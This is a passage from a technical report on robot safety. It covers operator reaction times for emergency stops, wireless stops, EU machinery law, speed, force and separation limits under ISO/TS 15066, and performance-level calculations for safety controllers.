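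People react more slowly when they are doing something else. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, asked nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24 to press a button they were holding when an industrial robot suddenly started. When they only watched the robot, the older group took 0.26 s on average and the younger group 0.24 s. When they also read numbers aloud from a screen, the times rose to 0.38 s and 0.31 s. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller robot, people rested a hand on its arm to feel it start. When they were reading and had to wait two or three minutes for the movement, they took 0.61 s with a hand at the button and 0.92 s with the hand away from it. Those who had to rely on hearing missed 30% of the starts at half a metre and 50% at a metre and a half.

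An earlier Japanese experiment, by Sugimoto and colleagues in 1984, measured how quickly people stopped a robot during teaching, when a worker guides it from a hand-held control called a teach pendant. According to Helander and colleagues, people pressed a button to raise the arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 s on average to press stop, and 1.42 s at two standard deviations above the average. At a teaching speed of 14 cm/s, the arm travels 20 cm in 1.42 s, which is about the closest a worker's face might be to it. Japan's industrial safety association therefore recommended 14 cm/s. American and international standards set the speed at 25 cm/s, which Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, the arm travels 36 cm in 1.42 s. ISO 10218-2:2025 still uses 25 cm/s as the upper limit for reduced speed.

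The last column below shows how far the bench arm would travel in these times at 1 m/s, plus 10 cm for braking. It leaves out any delay from the relays or brakes.

| Study | Situation | Response time | Travel of the bench arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helander and colleagues | watching for an overrun at 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 35 cm |
| Fukaya | older people watching, button in hand | 0.26 s | 36 cm |
| Fukaya | older people reading aloud, button in hand | 0.38 s | 48 cm |
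| Sugimoto and colleagues | arm approaches unexpectedly during teaching, average | 0.53 s | 63 cm |
| Fukaya | reading, hand away from the button | 0.92 s | 102 cm |
| Sugimoto and colleagues | the same test, two standard deviations slower | 1.42 s | 152 cm |

For a person half a metre from the tool, the 10 cm braking distance leaves 0.4 s to respond. The older group's average response time while reading is just under that limit. Assuming a normal distribution with the spread that Fukaya measured, about two in five of the group's responses would come too late.

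A larger or better-placed stop button saves only a little time. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested two button sizes in ten positions on a pendant, with twelve men who each made 60 stops. Moving the hand to the button took 0.11 to 0.17 s, not counting the time to notice the danger. The larger button was about 7% faster overall, and the best position was the front of the pendant. The bench arm travels 6 cm in the 0.06 s between the best and worst results.

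With an enabling switch, the worker does not have to reach for a stop button. The switch is a grip on the pendant that lets the robot move only while the worker holds it in a middle position. Letting go or clenching the hand, as a frightened person is likely to do, causes a protective stop. The switch suits teaching and testing, but nobody can hold it all day, so it is impractical for a robot that is supposed to work on its own.

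All these laboratory times are probably shorter than they would be in practice. The groups were small, and most of the participants knew that the robot would misbehave and had little to do except wait for it. Sudden movements are also easy to recognise as faults, whereas a learned policy may move the robot smoothly towards the wrong thing.

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) tested mistakes of that sort by asking 33 people to instruct a two-armed robot run by a large language model, and to say "stop" if it did something wrong. In some trials the robot deliberately picked up the wrong object. People interrupted it after 5.52 s on average, or 4.66 s when the robot's screen eyes showed an image of what it was attending to. Timing appears to have started with the robot's action rather than the first visible sign of the mistake, so these figures include much more than reaction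 time. They do show how long a person may need to work out what a robot is trying to do. The spoken command was also not an emergency stop, since it relied on speech recognition and the robot put down whatever it was holding before it halted.

People may also hesitate because stopping disrupts the work. In the model by Helander and colleagues, each person has a threshold for how suspicious a movement must look before they press the button, and pressure to keep a production line running raises that threshold. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar concern in a session where dancers improvised with two Franka arms while two team members stood by with the emergency stops. When an arm replayed the wrong recording and came surprisingly close to a table, one of them pressed her button. She was unsure whether she had pressed it properly, and worried about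 having stopped the session. A worker with a quota to meet has more reason to wait than she did, because her only task was to watch for trouble.

### Wireless stops

A mobile robot cannot trail a cable to a button on the wall, so its operator often carries a wireless stop that relies on a heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals.

The radio link adds a delay that a wired button doesn't have. Pressing the button normally sends a stop message at once. If interference blocks that message, the robot starts braking only when its timeout expires. With a timeout of 0.5 s and an operator who needs 1 s to react, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 m before braking. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more false stops at the edge of the radio's range.

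Too much range can also be a problem. An operator who has walked into the next hall may still be in radio contact, so the robot keeps running even though nobody with a stop button can see it. A wireless stop is useful only within the distance at which its holder can see the danger, and in a warehouse full of shelves that may be much shorter than the radio's range. For autonomous mobile machines with a remote supervisor, the Regulation permits remote starting and stopping only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive.

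The emergency stop button on a handset does not work if the handset is switched off or not paired with a machine. This is worse than having no button, because someone may waste critical time pressing it. ISO 13850 therefore calls for measures to keep people from confusing active and inactive buttons, such as a button that lights up red only when it works. It also requires at least one emergency stop that is permanently available on the machine itself.

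In a fleet of identical robots, each with its own handset, the operator may pick up the wrong handset. If robot 7 is pushing a colleague against a shelf and the operator stops robot 4 by mistake, robot 7 keeps pushing until the operator notices the error and finds the right button, perhaps two seconds later. The Regulation requires each remote control to identify its machine clearly, and each machine to respond only to its own controls. Large matching numbers on each robot and its handset are a cheap first step, but people under stress misread numbers.

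A single button that stops every robot in an area avoids the choice. The Regulation supports this for machines that work together by requiring their emergency stops to also halt related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. But one press also halts robots that were doing no harm, perhaps in front of an exit or with a load in the air. A false alarm causes more disruption in a larger fleet, which could make people slower to press the button. A reasonable compromise is a shared button for each zone that people can see at a glance, plus a button on every robot for anyone within reach.

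### What European law requires

The 2006 Machinery Directive sets the rules for machines sold in the European Union through 19 January 2027. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it the next day with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). The regulation applies directly in every member state.

The emergency stop clause hardly changes. A machine must have one or more emergency stop devices that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements, such as opening a gripper that has trapped a hand. It must latch and work in every operating mode. A separate clause adds that nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, so a policy may not override the button.

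The law exempts two groups of machines from the emergency stop requirement. The first is machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the danger. The second is portable hand-held and hand-guided machines, such as drills. The clause on stopping does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery, which has its own braking rules. On a wheeled robot with an arm, the clause therefore covers the arm but not the driving.

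The Regulation changes the rule on wireless control more. The Directive requires an automatic stop whenever correct control signals fail to arrive. Under the Regulation, a failed connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the automatic stop remains mandatory for remote-controlled mobile machinery. This leaves room for other machines to respond without stopping, which could matter for robots that fall over when they lose power. The manufacturer then has to show that the alternative is safe.

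Manufacturers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 robot standards gained harmonised status on 7 September 2026, but only under the Directive, which has less than five months left.

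## How do local governors limit speed, force and position?

A local governor acts without anyone having to notice a danger, unlike an emergency stop. However, it allows any movement within its limits, including harmful ones.

### Fixed limits

ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses for mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic limits on movement. A mechanical limit is a metal block that the joint runs into. An electro-mechanical limit is typically a switch that stops the joint at the end of its range. A software-based limit compares the measured position with a stored limit. A dynamic limit changes while the robot works, for instance by closing off half of the arm's range while someone loads parts on that side.

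To enforce a workspace boundary, the controller calculates the tool's position from the joint angles and compares it with virtual walls. The bench arm, which moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², needs 10 cm to stop. If crossing the wall triggers the stop, the wall must be at least 10 cm in front of whatever it protects, or 12 cm if the monitor takes 20 ms to respond. The controller can also slow the arm as it approaches the wall. At a distance of d metres, the arm can stop before the wall if its speed is at most √(2 × 5 × d) m/s, which is 0.45 m/s at 2 cm.

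A limit on tool speed is only as accurate as the tool length stored in the controller. A joint turning at 1 radian per second moves a point 0.8 m away at 0.8 m/s. If someone fits a screwdriver that is 20 cm longer than the stored length, the tip moves at 1 m/s while the controller still calculates 0.8 m/s.

Torque limits restrict how hard the arm can press, usually by capping the motor current, which is roughly proportional to torque. If the shoulder joint may apply 40 N·m more than it needs to hold up the arm, the arm can press with 50 N at a point 0.8 m from the joint, but with 200 N at 0.2 m. A torque limit does little to reduce the force of the initial impact, because most of that force comes from the arm's moving mass.

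A limit on speed, force or position can be an ordinary setting or a safety-rated function. An ordinary setting is a number in a script, a configuration file or the drive's memory. Other software may be able to change it, and it stops working if the computer that enforces it crashes. A safety-rated limit runs in a separate safety controller or in the safety functions of the drives. Two channels typically check the movement, and the robot stops if either detects a violation. A safety-rated limit can also be implemented in software. Omron's *Collaborative Robots Speed and Separation* defines safety-rated space limiting as a software or firmware limit with sufficient safety-rated performance.

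| Limit | Ordinary version | Safety-rated version | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint range | stored angle in the robot's controller | mechanical stop, or monitored joint angle | collisions within the range |
| Workspace | virtual walls in the motion software | monitored tool position | harm to anyone inside the walls |
| Speed | clamp on each command | monitored speed | slow crushing |
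| Torque or current | current limit in the drive | monitored torque or force | most of the first blow |

An ordinary governor usually reduces an excessive command and lets the work continue, while a safety-rated one usually stops the arm. It makes sense to use both and set the ordinary governor lower, for example at 0.9 m/s when the safety-rated limit is 1 m/s. Without the ordinary governor, a learned policy that often commanded 1.1 m/s would keep triggering stops, and someone would soon be tempted to raise the safety limit.

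The 2025 standards regulate how people set these limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules now call for identifiers and checksums on the settings of safety functions. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the settings. An inspector can compare it with the recorded value to check whether a setting has changed, but not whether the original setting was right.

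The required reliability of a robot's safety functions depends on the robot's class. Class I covers robots with moving parts of up to 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a top speed of 250 mm/s, and their safety functions need only PL b. All other robots belong to Class II, which needs PL d. The bench arm is in Class II because its speed is four times the Class I limit.

Hartmann and colleagues also list new functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, which can correct for the longer braking distance of an outstretched or loaded arm. If the bench arm must always be able to stop within 10 cm, it may move at up to 1 m/s when it can brake at 5 m/s². In a pose where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit falls to 0.77 m/s. More elaborate limiters recalculate the permitted command from the robot's current state.

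### Speed and separation monitoring

Fixed limits are the same whether or not anyone is near the robot. *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) describes two methods that take people into account. Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before anyone can touch it, while power and force limiting lets the robot touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them.

The first method needs a protective distance, the shortest gap between person and robot at which the robot can still stop in time. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula from the specification:

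S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

For the bench arm, suppose the whole system takes 0.1 s to react, the arm takes 0.2 s to brake, and the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. The specification assumes this walking speed if nothing measures the person's actual speed, and *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* traces it to another machine safety standard, ISO 13855.

| Term | Meaning | Bench arm |
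|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.48 m |
| S_r | distance the robot covers while it reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | distance the robot covers while it brakes | 0.10 m |
| C | how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | uncertainty about the person's position | depends on the sensor |
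| Z_r | uncertainty about the robot's position | usually very small |

The first three terms add up to 0.68 m, of which the person's own movement accounts for 0.48 m. The intrusion term C can be larger than all the other terms combined. A laser scanner near the floor detects ankles, so the designer has to allow for an arm stretched out ahead of the ankles. Allowing roughly 0.85 m for that arm brings the total to more than 1.5 m. A robot that could fall over would also need room for the fall.

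Instead of stopping at one fixed distance, the robot can slow down gradually. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the speed v that is allowed at a distance S, where v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration and T the reaction time:

v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

With C set to zero, the bench arm may move at up to 1 m/s when the person is 0.68 m away, 0.70 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.31 m/s at 0.3 m. At 0.16 m it must be stationary, because the person can cover that distance in the 0.1 s before the arm begins to react.

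Svarny and colleagues applied the fixed-distance version to a KUKA arm that also moved at up to 1 m/s but took 0.43 s to stop, and got a distance of 1.17 m. They located the person's head, shoulders, arms and hips with a depth camera and a neural network. Whether a learned detector can be part of a safety function is a separate question. Their calculation uses a reaction time of 0.1 s, counted from when the robot receives the stop signal, so it omits the time the camera and network took to find the person. Each additional 0.1 s would add 26 cm to the distance. They acknowledge that the system wasn't safety-rated.

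A slower robot doesn't always need less space. *Vision-Based Safety System* calculated that a small arm moving at only 0.5 m/s needed about 0.8 m. Its design allowed the arm 400 ms to stop, and a person walks 0.64 m in that time.

Faster sensing helps more. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the method as relying on external observer systems in the robot's work area. Sensors on the robot's own surface can shorten the reaction time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which a reaction time of 4 ms leads to a separation distance of 0.236 m, before the allowances for intrusion and the person's position. That distance is too short because it assumes that an arm moving at 5 m/s stops within 100 ms and 5 cm. Steady braking from that speed in 100 ms takes 25 cm, which brings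 the total to about 0.44 m. With the same 4 ms reaction time, the bench arm would need 0.43 m instead of the earlier 0.68 m.

In ISO 10218-2:2025, the distance formulas are in a binding annex, Annex L.

### Power and force limiting

Keeping 0.68 m between the person and the arm is often impractical at a shared workbench, because the arm would stop each time the person reached for the screws. Power and force limiting lets the arm keep moving, but slowly enough that the force and pressure of a collision stay below set limits.

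The limits depend on whether the body part can move away. In a free impact, which the standards call transient contact, the tool hits a hand in mid-air and the hand recoils. In clamping, which they call quasi-static contact, the tool traps the hand against the bench. For most body parts, the permitted force is twice as high in a free impact as in clamping, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one.

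To get from force to speed, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them that represents the tissue. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment, the compression and the force are at their highest. Momentum is conserved, so the energy stored in the spring is ½μv², where v is the speed of the impact and μ is the reduced mass:

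1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the constants for each part of the body. The table applies them to the bench arm's effective mass of 10 kg and doubles the listed force for free impacts.

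| Body part | Force limit, free / clamped | Stiffness k | Effective mass m_H | Speed limit, free impact | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 / 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.4 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Forearm | 320 / 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.2 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Chest | 280 / 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.6 m/s | 0.28 m/s |

The last column follows a recommendation by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the same collision model, in which the body part recoils. A trapped hand cannot recoil, so they treat its mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's full mass.

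At 1 m/s, the bench arm would hit a free hand with 206 N, which is within the limit, and a chest with 447 N, which is over it. It would hit a hand lying on the bench with 866 N, about six times the limit for clamping. To stay within the clamping limit, the arm would have to move at 0.16 m/s or less, which would be very slow if applied everywhere. The designer could instead apply this speed limit only where the tool can trap a hand, for example in the last 15 cm above the bench. Above that zone, the limit would still be 0.6 m/s if a chest could be in the way.

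The robot must stay within a pressure limit as well as a force limit. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force limits are usually stricter for broad surfaces such as the arm itself. Svarny and colleagues use a pressure limit of 240 N/cm² for a free impact on the chest. A flat tool with a contact area of 1 cm² may therefore press with 240 N, and the bench arm may move at 0.54 m/s. A screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm² may press with only 24 N, which limits the arm to about 5 cm/s, so in practice the screwdriver needs a guard.

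The speed limit also depends on estimates of mass. The specification estimates the robot's mass as the payload plus half the mass of all moving parts. The bench arm's 10 kg could be half of 16 kg of moving parts, plus 2 kg for the gripper and its load. But the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that the simple rule overestimates the mass in most cases and makes the robot needlessly slow. Zanella and colleagues agree that the rule is often too cautious, but warn that in some poses the real mass is higher than the estimate, which makes the speed limit too high.

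The two papers also disagree about ISO/TS 15066's assumption, used to derive its limit, that the bodies do not rebound after a collision. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework* calls this assumption highly conservative. Zanella and colleagues reply that the force peaks before any rebound begins, so a later rebound makes no difference. Their argument is convincing because the formula needs only the moment of greatest compression.

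The effective mass of a body part is partly a matter of judgement. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification counts it as 2 kg because some of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. It counts a standing person's thigh as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because the leg cannot recoil. It counts the hand as 0.6 kg, on the assumption that the hand moves almost on its own. If the forearm's 2 kg moves with the hand, the bench arm's speed limit for a free hand falls from 1.4 to 0.7 m/s.

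*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that power and force limiting alone keeps the robot slow even when nobody is near. Researchers therefore combine it with distance monitoring. Svarny and colleagues let their arm run at 1 m/s and slowed it to 0.42 m/s when a tracked point on the person's body came within 1.33 m. In the fastest of the shared-workspace versions they tried, the arm stopped only when the person's head came within 0.60 m, because the specification does not allow a moving robot to hit the head.

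They derived the reduced speed from a free impact on the chest, which they call the worst case, but this overlooks clamping. Their operator was replacing objects on the table, and if the arm traps a hand there at 0.42 m/s, the formula gives a force of about 400 N, which exceeds even the limit for a free impact.

The definitions leave room for such choices. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) compares two passages in the specification. One defines transient contact by the person's freedom to recoil, and the other adds that the contact is short. TÜV Austria, a testing company, published guidance that a contact is transient if the person can withdraw within 0.5 s. On that reading, the force limit for a hand that the robot pins to the bench and releases after 0.4 s is 280 N instead of 140 N.

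### Where the limits come from

The force and pressure limits are mostly based on thresholds for pain, not injury. According to Zanella and colleagues, the main source is a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Earlier recommendations from Germany's statutory accident insurers supplied further measurements and criteria. Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 includes the resulting limits unchanged.

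Basing the limits on pain is cautious, because pressure normally hurts before it injures. But the participants were healthy adults, so the limits may be too high for children or frail people. This matters more in a home than in a factory, where the standard assumes working adults.

The study also measured only slow pressing, so the doubled limit for free impacts is an extrapolation, though Zanella and colleagues consider it consistent with other biomechanical evidence. Treating tissue as a simple spring is also a simplification. According to the specification, its limits come from a restricted set of data and may change.

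Most data on actual injuries come from car safety research with corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and they describe broken bones and concussions better than cuts and bruises. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) reports tests meant to fill part of this gap, using pig tissue in place of human hands and fingers. One pendulum holds the tissue, and another, which represents the robot, swings an aluminium wedge, edge or thin sheet into it. These shapes resemble the tools and metal parts that robots handle. The rig recorded force 300 times a second, so it could miss the top of a short force peak.

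Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires integrators to measure forces and pressures on the finished installation instead of relying on calculations alone, and they expect this to raise costs. The choice of measuring device also matters. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a 5.3 kg device stood in for the hand. Using that mass in the formula would lower the bench arm's speed limit for a free hand from 1.4 m/s to 0.55 m/s. Such a test is stricter for a free hand, but may be more realistic for one that cannot move away easily.

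### Can the arm react after it touches someone?

Many robots can detect a collision without any sensors on their surface. The controller uses a model of the arm to calculate the torque each joint should need for the current movement. It compares this with the torque the joint sensors measure or, on cheaper arms, with an estimate from the motor current. If the difference exceeds a threshold, something is probably pushing against the arm.

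The calculation needs the arm's acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly. A common solution is to track momentum instead. The controller predicts how the arm's momentum should change under the known torques and compares the prediction with the momentum it gets from the measured speeds. The resulting signal r follows the outside torque τ_ext with a short lag:

dr/dt = K(τ_ext − r)

where K sets how quickly the signal responds. Suppose a person's forearm pushes with 20 N on the bench arm's tool, 0.8 m from the shoulder joint. This adds 16 N·m at that joint. With K at 100 per second and a threshold of 5 N·m, the controller detects the contact after 4 ms. If friction in the gears makes the readings so uncertain that the threshold has to be 12 N·m, detection takes 14 ms, and a steady push of less than 15 N goes unnoticed.

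A 1 kg payload adds about 8 N·m at the same joint, which looks like a collision unless the controller accounts for the payload's weight. A robot that runs a VLA may pick up objects that nobody has weighed, so the engineer has to estimate the load after each grasp or accept a less sensitive threshold.

Some poses also make contact hard to detect. Near a singularity, such as when the arm is fully stretched, a push along the arm produces hardly any torque at the joints. A robot manual reproduced by ManualsHive therefore warns against relying on the tool-force limit alone and recommends monitoring the joint torques as well.

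Detecting a collision within a few milliseconds may still be too late to reduce the peak force. In the spring model, the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds. The next table shows this time for the bench arm at 1 m/s, along with the peak force if the arm does not react and if it starts braking at 5 m/s² at the instant of contact, which is sooner than any real detector could trigger it.

| Contact | Time to peak force | Peak without reaction | Peak with instant braking |
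|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 4 ms | 206 N | 203 N |
| Free chest | 28 ms | 447 N | 409 N |
| Hand clamped on the bench | 18 ms | 866 N | 817 N |
| Hand clamped, soft cover on the tool | 53 ms | 297 N | 251 N |

Even a perfect reaction hardly changes the first three peaks. Braking a 10 kg mass at 5 m/s² takes only 50 N, which is small compared with the impact force.

In crash tests in 2007, Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove a lightweight arm into a car-industry dummy at up to 2 m/s. Head injury scores stayed very low, but detecting the collision and reacting to it did not noticeably reduce the first impact peak, because that peak passed too quickly. *A General Safety Framework* likewise cites two earlier studies to argue that robots that stop after detecting contact react too slowly to lower the first force spike much. Low head injury scores also don't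 prove that a robot is harmless. They come from car safety and mainly concern the brain, so they can stay low even when a sharp tool cuts the skin or a blow breaks a bone in the face.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller, tested in simulation, that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so that the formula permits a higher speed. This is reasonable for a slow push, but a hard blow to the hand peaks after 4 ms, which leaves the controller little time to act, so the arm's real mass matters. The higher speed would need to be confirmed by impact measurements.

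Contact detection is much more useful after the first peak in force. If the arm has trapped a hand and its joint controller keeps driving towards a target below the bench, the force climbs again until it is capped by the torque limit. A reaction within 50 ms can stop the arm or move it back long before 0.5 s has passed, after which only the lower limit applies. A policy with the timing of *Language-Forcing* might take 0.49 s to send its first command based on a new image, and it would also have to recognise from that image that the hand was trapped.

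A soft cover lowers the first peak. The last row of the table assumes a cover with a stiffness of 10 N/mm, which cuts the force on the trapped hand from 866 N to 297 N by spreading the impact over a longer time. The longer impact also leaves time for braking to take effect, and instant braking lowers the force by a further 15%. However, the cover would have to be more than 3 cm thick, and the force is still well above 140 N, so the arm also has to move more slowly.

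Some robot skins combine such padding with contact sensors. A local reflex path sends the sensor signal straight to the motor drives instead of through the main computer, so contact can stop the arm even if that computer has frozen or the policy is still executing an old series of movements. Shortening this path from 10 ms to 1 ms would preserve most of the benefit of instant braking for a tool with a thick cover, but would give almost no extra protection to a free hand hit by a hard, uncovered tool.

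A robot arm takes much longer to brake than to respond to a stop signal. In a simulated stop by Svarny and colleagues, the arm began to slow 8.6 ms after the signal arrived and took another 0.38 s to come to rest. A faster response would have saved at most 8.6 ms, whereas a lower speed at contact reduces both the braking time and the force of the impact.

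## How reliable and how independent must a safety layer be?

A speed limit of 1 m/s protects people only while the device that enforces it works. Engineers therefore estimate how often a safety function will fail dangerously, meaning it can't act when needed. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, expresses that estimate as a performance level (PL) from a to e. The failure rates below come from a guide by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

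| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

The last column gives the nearest grade in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, whose safety integrity levels (SIL) run from 1 to 4. Machine builders usually work with IEC 62061, which adapts that standard to machinery. The relay maker Pilz pairs the two scales the same way in its risk matrix. SIL 4 has no counterpart among the performance levels. A low enough failure rate is not enough for a grade, because the standards also set rules for software and for design errors, which do not occur at random.

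The level a function needs depends on how badly a person could be hurt without it, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The bench arm could put out an eye with a screwdriver in its gripper, and someone who reaches for screws more than once every 15 minutes counts as frequently exposed. The function needs PL d if that person can usually pull away in time, or PL e if the arm is too fast for that. According to IFA, only physical ways of escaping count, because a control component might be what has failed. A policy that has learned to slow down near people therefore doesn't count.

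The designer may go down one level if reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines indicates that a hazardous event is unlikely. Designers seldom have either for a robot with a newly trained policy.

### How the grade is built

The grade depends on the architecture category, the mean time to dangerous failure, the diagnostic coverage and the protection against common-cause failures. A channel is a complete path from input to output, and the category describes how the channels are arranged and how a single fault affects them. A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several supposedly separate channels.

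| Category | Arrangement | Effect of a single fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | one channel, basic safety principles | can disable the function | b |
| 1 | one channel of well-tried components | the same, but less likely | c |
| 2 | one channel with periodic tests | can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | two channels that detect some faults | function survives, but undetected faults can add up | e |
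| 4 | two channels that detect faults in time | function survives, even if faults add up | e |

A mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years means that about one in 100 such channels in continuous use will fail dangerously each year, not that each channel will last a century. The hourly rate is λ = 1/(100 × 8,760) = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, which on its own is only good enough for PL c. The standard caps the figure for each channel at 100 years (2,500 in Category 4), so designers cannot reach the higher PLs just by claiming excellent components.

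Two channels can do much better. The function is lost if one channel fails unnoticed and the other fails later, or if one event takes out both. A simplified version of the calculation in IEC 62061 is

dangerous failures per hour ≈ λ²(1 − DC)T + βλ

where DC is the diagnostic coverage, T the time in service and β the share of failures that hit both channels at once. The first term follows from the chance that a given channel has already failed unnoticed, which averages λ(1 − DC)T/2 over the service life. Multiplying by λ gives the rate at which the other channel then fails, and doubling allows for either channel failing first. The formula assumes that the robot stops whenever a check finds a fault.

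The next table uses 100-year channels and a service life of 20 years (175,200 hours). The 10% common-cause share is the cautious value that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives for the IEC 62061 calculation.

| Arrangement | Two separate failures | Common cause | Total per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no checks | – | – | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
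| Two channels, no checks, β = 10% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Two channels, DC = 93%, β = 10% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Two channels, DC = 99%, β = 10% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| Two channels, DC = 93%, β = 2% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |

Once the checks find most faults, making the channels more independent lowers the total more than improving the checks further. Cutting the common-cause share from 10% to 2% lowers it by 70%, whereas raising the coverage from 93% to 99% lowers it by about a tenth.

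Nobody can measure β on a new design, so ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist. Designers score points for measures such as separating the channels, giving them different designs and protecting them from electrical interference. Categories 2, 3 and 4 require at least 65 points out of 100.

A complete safety function also includes whatever detects the danger and whatever stops the motors, and the failure rates of all its parts add up. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite the company's reference design for a wired emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0 and the two contactors 1.45, for a total of about 7.4. The total for the same parts under IEC 62061 is 12.4, mainly because the contactors' contribution rises to 7.3. Both totals meet the requirements for the top grade, but the fivefold difference in the contactors' rate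 suggests that these figures are not precise predictions.

### An emergency stop on a single chip

Wen and Tan followed this procedure for the emergency stop they built at Volvo. One channel runs on a ready-made processor core and the other on a processor assembled from programmable logic. The two channels use different memory and separately written code. Each channel reads the button, decides whether to stop, and compares its decision with the other's.

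The chip maker's tools estimate a combined failure rate of 62 per billion hours, nearly all of it from temporary faults such as flipped memory bits. That is an average of one failure every 1,834 years, which the standard counts as 100 years. The estimate covers the chip but not the button, the wiring or the power supply.

For diagnostic coverage, they looked up each check in the standard's table of typical values.

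| Part | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 99% | 99% |
| Processor | 90% | 60% |
| Working memory | 90% | 90% |
| Program memory | 90% | 90% |
| Logic (average of the three rows above) | 90% | 80% |
| Outputs | 99% | 99% |
| Whole channel (average of inputs, logic and outputs) | 96% | 93% |

Both channels have medium diagnostic coverage. Together with Category 3, a high mean time to failure and a common-cause score of 80, this gives PL d. The standard's chart allows PL e in part of this range, but Wen and Tan claim only PL d because the prototype has no finished output stage.

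Even PL d is more than the evidence supports. Of the 80 common-cause points, 25 are for resistance to electromagnetic interference, which nobody tested on the prototype. Without those 25 points the score is 55, below the minimum of 65, so the design fails the requirements for Category 3. The missing test is a serious gap because the two processors are on the same chip. A disturbance on their shared power supply could corrupt both in the same way, and comparing their decisions would then not reveal the error.

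The 99% for the outputs is also doubtful. It relies on comparing the channels, which Wen and Tan acknowledge cannot detect a fault in the output stage after the decision. If the outputs counted as unchecked, the average would drop to 63% for channel A and just under 60% for channel B, and channel B's would be too low for any coverage grade.

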